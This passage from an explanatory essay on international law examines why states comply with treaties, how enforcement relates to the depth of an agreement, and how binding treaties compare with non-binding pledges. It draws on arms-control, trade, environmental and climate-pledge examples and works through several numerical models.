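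They assume instead that states tend to comply, and give three reasons. Officials have little time, so once a rule exists they usually follow it without reconsidering whether doing so is worthwhile. States also have an interest in the treaties they sign, since nobody can make them sign and they spend years shaping the text. Finally, governments feel bound by their agreements and react strongly when others break them. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have responded with a military or political move of its own. After the two countries banned such systems in a treaty, the same act would have put all cooperation between them at risk.

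Chayes and Chayes think most violations are not deliberate. Some come from ambiguous wording. SALT I, the 1972 arms agreement, for example, left room for a dispute about shelters over missile silos, which SALT II settled by banning shelters that interfered with verification. Others come from a lack of capacity. Chayes and Chayes cite a group of experts who found in 1990 that countries lacked the knowledge and technical expertise to report the data the Montreal Protocol required. Still others occur because large social and economic changes take time, or because circumstances change in ways a government cannot control.

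If this diagnosis is right, punishment is mostly irrelevant. Sanctions are expensive and hard to organize, and they may not work, so states seldom impose them. The managerial school prefers to settle disputes about what a rule means, give technical and financial help, and make each party's conduct visible to the others.

*On Compliance* also contains two warnings against reading too much into compliance. First, the members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed. Second, governments that doubt the parties will comply may refuse strict rules and settle for "a looser, more general engagement". Chayes and Chayes defend such agreements as a possible start to more serious efforts. Downs and colleagues built their objection on the same observation.

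### The selection argument

Downs and colleagues explain the objection with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music budgets have done harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now have 75 percent fewer rehearsals, and fifteen in a rival district that has made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals do not make orchestras better. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, from Mahler or Stravinsky to Haydn. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces, she can learn little about the effect of the cuts from the number of mistakes.

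For treaties, violations are the mistakes, enforcement is the rehearsal and depth is the difficulty of the music. The argument has four premises:

1. Parties choose their agreements. Governments can write a treaty with any limit they like, or none.
2. They rarely spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect the parties to keep breaking.
3. The deeper an agreement, the more a party can gain by breaking it while the others keep it, and the more punishment it takes to remove the temptation.
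4. Governments are often unable or unwilling to punish one another.

Most agreements without serious enforcement will therefore be shallow, and the parties will mostly keep them. The overall compliance rate should be high even if deep agreements collapse without enforcement, so it provides little evidence of how governments would behave under an agreement that required more of them.

Chayes and Chayes come close to accepting the first two premises, since they expect compliance partly because states write treaties to suit themselves. The dispute is mainly about how often states gain by breaking an agreement. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, every driver had to change a lifelong habit overnight, but hardly anyone was tempted to cheat, because staying on the left meant meeting oncoming cars. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, and even a deep agreement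 of this kind needs little enforcement. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, but each does better still by cheating. Downs and colleagues think that most important treaties on matters such as tariffs and weapons are prisoner's dilemmas or something similar. They admit that "the argument fizzles" if such situations turn out to be rare.

The rarity of sanctions is as hard to interpret as the rate of compliance. Downs (1998) points out in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that nobody has to carry out a threat that works. Governments also settle many disputes privately, but they may do so because they would otherwise face a formal case, much as defendants accept plea bargains because they could face a trial.

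### The tariff model

Downs and colleagues use a model of two trading countries to show how depth depends on punishment. Without an agreement, each country charges a tariff of 100 percent. Both would gain if they both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cut. A treaty commits them to the same cut. If one cheats, both return to the 100 percent tariff for a set number of periods.

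A government keeps the treaty if it would gain less by cheating now than it would lose during the punishment. Because the losses come later, they count for less. The model uses a discount factor of 0.95, so a benefit in the next period is worth 95 percent as much as the same benefit today.

A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, from 100 to 95, needs a punishment lasting two periods to deter cheating. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of punishment can support a cut of at most 37.19 percent, which leaves tariffs at about 63 percent, and only if the threat is never to cooperate again. Beyond that point, a government would cheat even if it knew that cheating would end the agreement for good.

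The 37.19 percent figure depends on the payoffs that Downs and colleagues assumed, so it is not a forecast for real tariffs. The more general result is that deeper agreements need more punishment. The punishment must cost the cheater at least as much as cheating brought in, but it need not match the harm done. It could be a tariff, a fine or the loss of a promised loan.

### An example to check by hand

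A simpler example has the same structure. Two neighbouring countries each produce smoke that drifts over the other. A country that cuts its smoke bears the whole cost, and its neighbour gets the whole benefit. In each year a country's payoff is:

payoff = b × neighbour's cut − (k ÷ 2) × own cut²

Let b be 10 and k be 1. Without an agreement, neither country cuts anything, because each bears the cost of its own cut and gains nothing from it. The baseline cut is therefore zero, so the depth of an agreement is the cut it requires.

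If both countries cut by an amount c, each receives 10c − c²/2 a year. This is highest when c is 10, which gives each country 50. But a country that cheats for a year saves the cost of its own cut, c²/2, and still benefits from its neighbour's cut. The neighbour then stops cutting, and both lose the benefits of the agreement for as long as the punishment lasts.

Suppose the governments are very impatient, with a discount factor of 0.3. A government punished for one year, starting next year, then loses 0.3 times the yearly payoff from the agreement. If the punishment is permanent, the government loses 0.3 + 0.3² + 0.3³ and so on, which adds up to 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43 times the yearly payoff.

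| Cut each promises | Yearly payoff if both comply | Gain from cheating | Cost of one-year punishment | Cost of permanent punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 9.6 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 11.3 | 16.1 |
| 6 | 42 | 18 | 12.6 | 18 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 15 | 21.4 |

A one-year punishment can sustain a cut of 4 but not 5. The exact limit is where the gain from cheating equals the loss from punishment, c²/2 = 0.3 × (10c − c²/2), which gives c = 6 ÷ 1.3, or about 4.6. With permanent punishment, the same calculation gives 6.0. Both limits are below the best cut, which is 10.

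Now suppose a researcher studies many pairs of countries like these. Some can threaten only a one-year punishment, so they sign agreements to cut by 4.6. Others can threaten permanent punishment and sign agreements to cut by 6. All of them comply. The stronger punishment has made the agreements 30 percent deeper, but if she compares only compliance rates, she finds no difference between the groups and concludes that stronger punishment has no effect.

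The example also suggests how both schools could be right about different agreements. A country that agrees to a cut of 0.5 gains only 0.125 by cheating. Habit, or the reluctance to break one's word that Chayes and Chayes describe, could easily outweigh that gain without any punishment. A cut of 10 is twenty times as deep, but the gain from cheating is 50, or four hundred times as large, so the same reluctance might not be nearly enough to prevent cheating.

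Depth here depends on how much the governments care about the future as well as on punishment. If their discount factor were as high as 0.5, permanent punishment would support the full cut of 10.

### Arms, warships, trade and oil tankers

If Downs and colleagues are right, most weakly enforced treaties should be shallow. The arms agreements of the 1970s fit this prediction well. SALT I froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it allowed the Soviet Union to finish those it had under construction. Both sides could add missiles on submarines and improve the missiles they had. SALT II closely matched what the two sides were planning anyway.

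Three later treaties are harder to explain. The 1987 INF Treaty eliminated intermediate- and shorter-range missiles, a 1990 treaty greatly reduced conventional forces in Europe, and the 1991 START treaty cut the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 percent and their warheads by more. All three look deep, and none had formal enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues accept that deep agreements of this kind exist, but their doubt about START's Soviet baseline applies to all three.

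This doubt is reasonable for START, which the two sides signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. It is weaker for the INF treaty, signed four years before. Soviet policy may already have changed enough by 1987 to lower the baseline, but showing this would take evidence of what Soviet leaders would have done without the treaty. If a researcher lowers the baseline whenever a deep treaty survives without enforcement, no treaty can count against the theory.

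A better defence is that formal provisions are only part of enforcement. Each superpower could have answered a serious violation by building more weapons. According to Dai, a political scientist, Downs and colleagues showed that the expectation of such punishment helped some American–Soviet agreements hold.

Downs and colleagues also concede that deep cooperation needs little enforcement when circumstances make cheating less attractive. They think that new technology, changes in relative prices, domestic political change and new ideas have together produced more cooperation and compliance than all dispute settlement and enforcement. They still recommend enforcement because governments know how to use it, while nobody knows how to bring about favorable changes in prices or ideas.

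Governments sometimes sign a deep agreement that lacks effective enforcement and then break it. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set exceptionally ambitious limits on warships. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one were each 20 percent larger than announced, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. Downs and colleagues argue that unclear wording explains some violations, such as those involving naval bases, but not the oversized ships.

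In trade, enforcement became stronger as commitments became deeper. Under GATT, the agreement that preceded the WTO, either side in a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used authorized sanctions only once. The United States restricted sugar imports and Japan restricted beef and citrus, and Downs and colleagues blame most such violations on pressure from domestic interest groups rather than confusion about the rules. The Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, removed many of the worst trade barriers and ended the veto. Rulings then took effect unless every member objected, and if a government ignored one, the other side automatically received permission to retaliate.

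According to Downs, the history of the negotiations suggests that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without the stronger enforcement. This history is good evidence of what governments believed but weaker evidence that the enforcement was necessary, because governments that had become keener on free trade might have wanted both lower barriers and a better court.

Oil tanker rules allow a comparison within one industry. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran from three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to an equipment rule, which required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks so that it would not mix with oil. Compliance was almost perfect, even though owners had strong reasons not to install the tanks, which were expensive and left less room for cargo.

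The managerial school counts the new tanker rule as a success for transparency, since an inspector can see a tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues reply that transparency worked because punishment could follow. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator some $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine for a discharge. The rule also shows why high compliance does not prove that a commitment is shallow, since tanker owners were making a large and costly change they would have preferred to avoid.

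### Fifty environmental agreements

Individual cases are easy to pick to suit an argument, so Downs and two colleagues examined all fifty multilateral environmental agreements in a United Nations register that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had either no enforcement provisions or only nonbinding arbitration. Five had wording too vague to classify, such as a right to take "appropriate action". The remaining ten provided for specific sanctions, a procedure for imposing sanctions, fines, or enforcement in domestic law.

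The team scored each agreement separately for enforcement and depth. The two scores had a correlation of 0.74, and one that high would be very unlikely if they were unrelated. Differences in one score account statistically for about 55 percent of the variation in the other. Downs concludes that the agreements requiring the deepest cooperation also have the strongest enforcement.

But the depth score measured how much members' behaviour had changed since they signed, according to published accounts, rather than what the agreements required. Suppose two treaties each require members to halve their emissions, but only one imposes fines. Members obey the treaty with fines and ignore the other. By the definition of depth used so far, the two are equally deep if the baselines are the same. On Downs's scale, the obeyed treaty would score high and the ignored one zero, so enforcement would appear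 to correlate with depth even though both treaties required the same cuts.

The score is therefore a rough measure, closer to one of effectiveness than of depth. It uses the status quo at signing as the baseline, so it includes any improvement that would have happened without the treaty. The correlation could mean that governments add enforcement to deep agreements, that enforcement makes governments keep their agreements, or both. Any of these would count against the view that enforcement is irrelevant, but only the first supports the claim that weakly enforced agreements require less.

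The team also picked out two groups from the same fifty agreements. Seven had started with few members and much stronger enforcement, and fourteen had started with wide membership, soft duties and no coercion. On the same scale, the median agreement among the seven was 53 percent deeper. Nearly a third of the fourteen appeared to have achieved nothing.

To test whether enforcement helps, researchers would want to compare many deep agreements that differ only in whether they have it. Downs points out that if his theory is right, they will find very few deep agreements that lack enforcement.

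### When enforcement is not the obstacle

An agreement can also be shallow because the parties could not agree on who should give up what. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, captures this by adding a bargaining stage before the enforcement stage of the usual model. Two governments must first agree on a deal, but each prefers different terms and can hold out in the hope that the other will give in.

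Patience helps governments keep a deal, as in the smoke example, but Fearon shows that it can make the deal harder to reach. A government that cares about the future has more to gain from better terms and loses less by waiting for them. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest outcome consistent with the model, the two sides take a year on average to agree. With a discount rate of 5 percent, his formula gives two years.

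States have little reason to fight over terms that nobody will keep, so stronger enforcement can make them bargain harder. In Fearon's account of the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let deadlines pass while they argued about farm subsidies because they expected the result to bind them. Enforcement can therefore delay deeper agreements even as it makes them possible.

Fearon accepts the selection argument and makes a version of it himself. Governments that expect to be unable to enforce any deal will not negotiate seriously, so a researcher who studies only serious negotiations will underestimate how much enforcement matters. But Fearon objects that Downs and colleagues show that the arms agreements changed little without showing that American and Soviet leaders wanted deeper agreements and gave them up for lack of enforcement.

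Evidence from the 1950s gives some support to both views. American officials said they could not check whether Moscow was keeping an agreement without inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union refused inspections because it expected inspectors to spy, as its leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American envoy. The agreement the two countries reached in 1963 banned nuclear tests that each could easily detect from outside. But many American officials in the 1950s did not want a deep agreement, even one they could verify. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return.

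Even where high compliance reflects a shallow agreement, stronger enforcement may not produce a deeper one. It would help governments that want a deep agreement and do not trust each other to keep it, but it would do little for governments still holding out for better terms.

The managerial remedies also have limits. Downs argues that ambiguity and incapacity are partly matters of choice. Negotiators may write a vague clause because they cannot agree on a clear one, and asking them to clarify it later then only revives the disagreement. A government also decides how much money and staff to give the officials who carry out a treaty, and it has less reason to do the work itself if other countries pay for whatever it leaves undone.

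Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, finds that some European Union (EU) member states violate EU rules because they lack the administrative capacity to apply them, while others would rather avoid the cost of adjusting. The EU therefore uses both help and punishment. It pays for some of the adjustment, gives new members extra time and publishes guidance on unclear rules. If a state still does not comply, the European Commission can bargain with it, take it to court and eventually seek sanctions. Tallberg considers this combination highly effective, and finds that systems relying on help or punishment alone often do worse. A government that has received this help has few excuses left if its case reaches court.

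## Legality, substance and structure, and the trade-offs among them

Governments that negotiate an agreement choose how deep to make it, how to enforce it, and whether to make it legally binding. Downs and colleagues say little about the last choice because nearly all the agreements they study are treaties. Raustiala considers the three choices together. He divides every agreement into legality, substance and structure, and asks how a change in one affects the others.

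### Three parts of an agreement

Legality is whether an agreement is legally binding. Raustiala calls a binding agreement a contract and a non-binding one a pledge. The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals is a contract. The Basel Accord of 1988, on how much capital banks should hold, is a pledge, and the committee that wrote it says it never intended its conclusions to have legal force. Negotiators sometimes state an agreement's legal status in its title, as in the 1992 Rio conference's statement on forests, whose title begins "Non-Legally Binding".

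Raustiala limits substance to depth, as Downs and colleagues define it, rather than including everything an agreement covers. Structure means the rules for monitoring the parties and penalizing violations. An agreement can have one without the other. The legal scholars Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, note that the Genocide Convention has no formal monitoring system. Yet the political scientist Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, counts it among the treaties with punishment provisions, because members may complain to the UN Security Council.

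Legality can change while depth stays the same. In May 2002 Presidents Bush and Putin signed a treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. In a fact sheet that day, the White House called the treaty legally binding and said it codified deep reductions the two presidents had already announced. The treaty made the cuts a legal obligation without making them larger. Measured against the announced plans, it had almost no depth at signing, except as a promise not to reverse course.

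Raustiala treats depth and structure as matters of degree. A tariff cut can be any size, and monitoring can range from nothing to surprise inspections. He sorts agreements into deep and shallow, or strong and weak, only to keep the analysis simple. But he thinks legality has just two values, because a legal duty either exists or doesn't. He cites the philosopher David Hume, who wrote that half rights and half obligations seem natural in common life but are absurd in law. In a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, it was difficult to say whether an exchange of notes amounted to a treaty, but the International Court of Justice still ruled simply that it did. Raustiala considers such cases highly unusual.

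He leaves precision out of his scheme. Exact rules are not always better than general standards, and which is better depends largely on who applies the text later. For example, an air services agreement between the United States and Britain contained a duty of "best efforts", and arbitrators in a dispute about charges at Heathrow airport had to work out what that duty required.

This is a fair reason not to count precision as a strength in itself, but leaving it out makes depth harder to measure. Suppose a country promises a "substantial" reduction in its phosphorus discharges. If reasonable people could take that to mean anything from 5 to 40 tonnes less than it would otherwise discharge, the depth of the promise is also anything from 5 to 40 tonnes. Vagueness may also affect how much governments promise. Tørstad and Wiborg (2023), in *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*,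 find that ambiguity encourages cautious pledges, which governments then keep more often. They also think some governments with ambiguous targets would pledge more if there were less ambiguity. Ignoring precision is riskiest where no outsider will interpret the text, as with a voluntary AI safety framework.

### Is there such a thing as soft law?

Raustiala criticizes the term "soft law" because it doesn't distinguish a lack of legality from a lack of substance or structure. The term was already familiar in 1983, when the lawyer Joseph Gold remarked that people still disagreed about its meaning. Some lawyers use it for texts that lack legality because they are nonbinding, such as the Basel Accord. Others use it for clauses in a binding treaty that lack substance because they only encourage the parties to do something, and still others for binding rules that lack structure because nobody can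 enforce them.

Lawyers who work on national law do without the term "soft law". The US National Environmental Policy Act requires the government to use "all practicable means" to coordinate its plans, which is vague, and judges are unlikely to enforce many constitutional rules, yet Americans regard both as law. Raustiala also objects to using influence to decide whether something is law, because national laws range from very effective to pointless and all of them are law.

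Abbott and colleagues also separate features that the term "soft law" runs together, but they draw the lines in different places.

| Feature of an agreement | Abbott and colleagues | Raustiala |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it binds | Obligation, a matter of degree | Legality, yes or no |
| How exact it is | Precision | Left out |
| Courts and other outside bodies | Delegation | Part of structure |
| Monitoring and penalties by the parties themselves | Left out | Part of structure |
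| Depth | Left out | Substance |

Abbott and colleagues would give a treaty with a generous escape clause a lower score for obligation. Raustiala would consider the treaty as much a contract as any other, but would say the clause makes it shallower, since a party could use the clause to go back to what it would have done anyway.

Guzman and Meyer argue that legality comes in degrees, and they see soft law as a continuum from fully binding treaties to purely political positions. Heads of state and cabinet ministers usually make clear whether an agreement binds. But lower-level officials write most agreements, with less time and attention to detail, and they may use treaty language in a text they do not intend as a treaty. If it is unclear whether a text binds, governments will feel more pressure to comply than they would with a clearly nonbinding pledge, but less than with a clearly binding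 treaty.

SALT II is one of Guzman and Meyer's examples. President Carter signed it in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Reagan administration announced in 1982 that it would not seek ratification either. But Reagan said that the United States would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides kept to them for several years. Guzman and Meyer think one could call this soft law or a mere political commitment.

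Guzman and Meyer also point to the rulings of international courts. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice ruled that a country may use force to defend an ally only if the ally has suffered an armed attack. The ruling does not bind other countries, but any complete account of the law of collective self-defence must include it. Guzman and Meyer argue that such rulings do not fit a sharp distinction between binding and non-binding.

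Court rulings are weak evidence against Raustiala's position because, as Guzman and Meyer acknowledge, he is writing about agreements. Their argument about unclear texts is better, but it concerns what people believe. If lawyers see a 60 percent chance that a court would treat a text as binding, governments may take it more seriously than a pledge and less seriously than a treaty. A political scientist needs that estimate to predict behaviour, but a court that hears the case must still rule that the text is either binding or not. Raustiala's claim that the distinction between binding and non-binding agreements matters to governments is weaker, because he himself cites the legal scholar Steven Ratner, who suggested that many officials are unaware of it and often do not care.

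### The Helsinki Final Act as a pledge

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, Western countries and the Soviet bloc promised, among other things, to respect human rights. The Act's legal status is clear, since President Ford stressed before signing it that it was neither a treaty nor legally binding. The depth of the commitment varied by country. Norway could respect freedom of conscience without changing its behavior, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop imprisoning people for their opinions. The legalization table puts the Act in the same row as technical standards, although few governments would resist those standards as strongly as the Soviet Union resisted freedom of conscience.

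People disagreed about the importance of the Helsinki Final Act from the start. In 1976 Harold Russell, the chief American negotiator, published an article about it called "Brobdingnag or Lilliput?", after the lands of giants and of tiny people in *Gulliver's Travels*. The political scientist Daniel Thomas later linked the act's human rights norms to the end of communism.

If Thomas is right, the Act is a problem for anyone who identifies law by its effects. Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope write that law's existence "is best measured by the influence it exerts". By that test, the Act would have become law over the following decade or so, even though the governments had agreed that it was not law and never changed their minds. In Raustiala's terms, it was a pledge throughout, and how much change it caused is a question about its effectiveness.

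### Two arguments about form and depth

Once legality and depth are separate, it makes sense to ask whether they go together. Two plausible arguments give opposite answers.

One trade-off is that binding form makes promises shallower, because the parties leave a margin in case they fall short. Suppose a government is willing to build new sewage works as part of an agreement with its neighbours, and would not build them otherwise. It expects the works to cut the nitrogen in its rivers by 50 percent, but the cut could be as small as 30 percent. In a ministerial declaration, it might promise 50 percent. In a treaty, its lawyers will probably advise it to promise 30 percent, which it can achieve even if the works perform poorly. The treaty is then 20 percentage points shallower, although the rivers and the sewage works are the same in both cases.

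*The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman 2003) gives a numerical example of a similar effect. The United States and India negotiate an agreement on Indian workers providing telephone support to American firms' customers. The terms that are best for the two countries together bring a total benefit of 100. But there is a 50 percent chance that the United States will break the agreement, under pressure from people who want the jobs at home, and this would damage its reputation by 30. The expected value is 100 − 0.5 × 30 = 85. Weaker terms bring a benefit of only 95, but the United States would break them just 10 percent of the time, so the governments choose them for their higher expected value of 95 − 0.1 × 30 = 92.

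The damage to reputation matters so much because India does not receive what the United States loses. Breaking a treaty therefore usually leaves the two states worse off in total, whereas a company that breaks a contract usually pays the other company damages, which keeps the money between them.

If breaking the agreement caused a loss of only 10, the governments would instead choose the ambitious text, which would be worth 95, compared with 94 for the weaker one. The two texts are equally good at a loss of 12.5. If breaking a treaty causes a loss of 30 and breaking a pledge causes a loss of 10, the same two governments would write a shallower treaty and a deeper pledge. This assumes that they would break the pledge no more often than the treaty, which is optimistic because breaking the pledge causes a smaller loss.

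The opposing argument is that governments make deep promises binding because they fear that others will cheat. A country that scraps half its missiles, or opens its market to foreign steel, stands to lose a great deal if its partner does not do the same, so it will want the most binding promise it can get. For a shallow agreement, the same government may not bother with a treaty. This resembles the relation between depth and enforcement that Downs and colleagues describe, with legal form as one of the protections against cheating.

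Contracts should be shallower than pledges on average if the wish for a margin is the stronger force, and deeper if the fear of cheating is stronger. The two arguments are compatible because they start from different points in the negotiation. A government that wants a margin already knows that the text will be a treaty and adjusts what it promises, while a government that fears cheating already knows what it wants the others to promise and picks a legal form to protect it. Both can happen in the same negotiation, and then the correlation between legal form and depth could be positive, negative or zero.

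### Who gains, who is hurt and who can refuse

Raustiala explains which effect wins by asking who benefits from the agreement, whom a violation hurts, and who has the power to block it.

In trade, the beneficiaries are concentrated. If Chile raised its tariff on shoes above its agreed ceiling, foreign shoe exporters would notice at once and complain to their governments. Exporters want low tariffs and promises that other governments can hold Chile to, so they push for depth and legality together. Arms control is similar, because a country that secretly keeps its missiles endangers the government it made the promise to.

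Human rights agreements are different because a violation mainly hurts the violator's own people. Guzman and Meyer give the example of a party to the main UN treaty on civil and political rights breaking its ban on retroactive criminal laws. The other parties would hardly respond by passing retroactive laws of their own, and the violator would hardly care if they did. Governments therefore have little to fear from cheating and little reason to insist that a deep promise be binding. Violations of many environmental agreements do cross borders, but the benefits of compliance are diffuse. Cleaner air is worth a little to each of millions of people, while the cost of filters would fall on specific companies.

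Campaigners may still insist on a treaty. The governments that would have to change most can then refuse to sign unless the others accept a weaker text, so the campaigners give up depth to get legal form. How much depth they give up depends on who has a veto. A treaty can go ahead without a reluctant country if that country's participation is not essential. Some governments also face vetoes at home. Under the traditional American procedure, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so a third of the senators plus one can block it. Guzman and Meyer caution against overstating this obstacle, since a president can often use a procedure that requires only simple majorities in both houses, or no vote at all.

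This account fits trade and human rights well. It fits the Montreal Protocol less well, because everyone benefits a little from the ozone layer, yet governments made the protocol binding and required large cuts in the chemicals that destroy it. The beneficiaries may have been more concentrated than they look, if some chemical companies expected to earn money from substitutes. But identifying beneficiaries this way requires a lot of judgment, and an analyst who already knows whether a treaty is deep will usually be able to find a suitable one.

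### Deep pledges

A pledge allows a government to promise a lot while it is still unsure what keeping the promise will cost, because it can fall short without breaking the law if the cost turns out to be too high. In the sewage example, the government was willing to promise 50 percent only because achieving 35 would not breach a treaty.

Guzman and Meyer agree with Raustiala that pledges will often change behaviour more than contracts would. A contract is more effective if everything else is equal, but a state that accepts a non-binding text can ask for larger promises in return. If the government with the sewage works pledges to cut nitrogen by 50 percent and cuts it by 40, it breaks its pledge. Comparing only compliance would therefore favour a treaty under which it promised and achieved a 30 percent cut, even though it removed more nitrogen under the pledge.

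Raustiala thinks deep pledges are rare despite this advantage. Part of his explanation is that domestic groups that campaign for an agreement usually demand a binding one. They believe contracts have more effect on what governments do. Contracts are also more public and get more oversight, which gives these groups more opportunities to influence policy. If they win contracts on the issues they care about most, the remaining pledges will mostly concern matters where little is at stake.

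Guzman and Meyer doubt that campaign groups would keep insisting on binding agreements if pledges sometimes served them better. These groups take part in politics year after year and should eventually learn from experience. Groups new to international politics might still make the mistake, because they are used to national courts. Binding form also doesn't guarantee campaign groups a say, since American law lets the administration report a binding agreement to Congress up to sixty days after making it.

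It is also less clear now that governments prefer contracts. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) finds that non-binding agreements have become more prevalent, and that many of the most consequential American agreements of recent years are non-binding in whole or in large part. A consequential agreement need not be deep, but Raustiala's 2005 view that pledges are the exception still needs checking against what governments have done since.

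A pledge is also easier for the other parties to abandon. Some scholars say that states choose pledges because they dislike risk. Guzman and Meyer reply that a pledge may increase a state's risk by making its partners less reliable. They add that a state has thousands of legal commitments, so its reputation is unlikely to depend on any one of them. This weakens the simplest version of the margin argument, in which governments promise too little because they fear failure. It does not affect Guzman's call-centre version, in which governments compare only average results.

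Pledges can loosen, as happened in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 45 members follow non-binding rules on nuclear exports. The rules clearly prohibited civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a nuclear deal with India on its own, and Congress changed American law to permit it. Many members criticized the deal, but the group accepted it in September 2008. Guzman and Meyer regard such episodes as a possible advantage of soft law, because one country can update an outdated rule without waiting for everyone to agree. But any country that had relied on the restriction lost it because a powerful member no longer liked it.

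Deep pledges may also go unfulfilled. Tørstad, Hovi and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Ambition Trap* that this could happen under the Paris Agreement on climate change, which has no enforcement mechanism. The agreement's long-term targets require very ambitious pledges, but such pledges could lead to widespread noncompliance.

### What treaties leave out

Raustiala's third part, structure, involves similar trade-offs. The obvious reading of Downs and colleagues is that an agreement without enforcement is probably shallow, but Guzman gives another reason why governments might leave enforcement out. In his example, two countries each gain 5 if both keep an environmental agreement and nothing if both break it. The chance that they keep it is 50 percent, so each expects 2.5. Adding a clause that lets either country take the other to a tribunal would raise that chance to 60 percent, but each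 would lose 2 in reputation if they broke the agreement. With the clause, each expects 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2, so they leave it out. They would include it if it raised the chance above about 64 percent.

The example also links depth to enforcement. If a deeper agreement were worth 10 to each country, each would expect 5 without the clause. With the clause, and the original 60 percent chance, each would expect 6 − 0.8 = 5.2. The countries would want the clause they rejected for the shallower agreement, even though it deters violations no better than before. Other things equal, deeper agreements should have more enforcement. But a missing clause is weak evidence about any single agreement, because the parties may have left it out to avoid its drawbacks.

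Real treaties vary a good deal. Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 treaties from the United Nations treaty register. One group of coders recorded the problems the parties faced, and a separate group recorded the provisions in the treaties.

| Subject | Treaties in the sample | Share with formal punishment provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 46% |
| Human rights | 41 | 44% |
| Security | 47 | 17% |
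| Environment | 43 | 9% |
| All | 234 | 33% |

Strong incentives to cheat make a punishment provision about 30 percentage points more likely on average. The effect rises to 42 points where a government needs protection against its own future changes of mind. This supports the view that governments add enforcement when they fear cheating. Only six of the treaties offer help to members that have trouble complying, the remedy that Chayes and Chayes recommend. Koremenos's statistical model correctly predicts whether punishment is included for about 85 percent of the treaties, compared with 67 percent for guessing "no punishment" every time.

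The model gives fourteen treaties at least a 50 percent probability of having a punishment provision, but they have none. Half of them concern human rights. Koremenos thinks governments may have left punishment out on purpose while understanding that it was possible. Her leading example of such a treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no formal punishment provisions although its members face strong temptations. Governments may have wanted to remain free to be lenient with their friends. The members of the fourteen treaties do tend to differ more in how democratic they are by two common measures, but not by a third.

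Koremenos's sample cannot settle the argument about legality and depth. She classified the problems that governments were trying to solve, but did not measure how much each treaty required them to change. The sample also contains only registered treaties, so they cannot be compared with pledges like the Helsinki Final Act.

A state that joins a treaty can sometimes attach a reservation, a statement that exempts it from certain provisions or changes their legal effect. Koremenos reports in *The Continent of International Law* that states had attached reservations to 32 percent of the human rights treaties in her sample by the time they entered into force, but to only 1 percent of the economics treaties. The two groups have punishment provisions about equally often. It looks as if governments accepted binding form and formal punishment in human rights treaties and then took back some of the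 substance, as Raustiala's account would predict where violations do not hurt the other parties. Some of the difference is probably because many economics treaties have only two parties, who can write any exception straight into the text.

Legal form therefore cannot serve even as a rough proxy for depth, because a proxy has to vary in a known direction with what it measures. Binding status may indicate depth in a tariff treaty, where exporters demanded protection against cheating, but in a human rights treaty it may indicate that reluctant governments got a weaker text in exchange for signing. To know which way to adjust, an analyst would have to find out who wanted the agreement, who would have to change their behavior, and what they would have done without it, which is most of what she needs to estimate depth directly.

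## Business-as-usual baselines and the ambition of emissions pledges

People have worked harder to estimate depth directly in climate policy than in any other field. Governments state their pledges in tonnes, or in percentages that analysts can convert to tonnes. They also publish their yearly emissions, and several research groups project what those emissions would be without further action. Commentators call a demanding pledge "ambitious", which can mean deep, stringent or adequate. Most of the argument over whether a pledge is deep is about the baseline.

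### Four kinds of baseline

The simplest baseline is what a country emitted in some past year. It needs no forecast, and anyone can check it. But it correctly estimates what the country would have emitted later only if the effects of economic growth, new technology and existing laws happen to cancel out. Governments also choose the year. In 2015 Japan promised to emit 26 percent less in 2030 than in 2013, when most of its nuclear plants were idle after the Fukushima accident and its power companies were burning more coal and gas instead. Measured against 1990, the promised cut was only about 18 percent.

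A second baseline is business as usual, a projection of emissions without new policy. The forecaster starts from expected economic growth, then estimates how much energy the economy will use and how fast equipment will become cleaner and cheaper. The projection includes the laws in force on a cut-off date and ignores later ones. Some forecasters also leave out existing climate laws, which raises the baseline further.

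South Korea has stated the same 2030 target against two baselines. It first promised to emit 37 percent less in 2030 than its business-as-usual projection of 851 million tonnes. In 2020 it restated the target as 24.4 percent below its 2017 emissions. Both versions allow about 536 million tonnes, so they are equally deep, although the second percentage is a third smaller.

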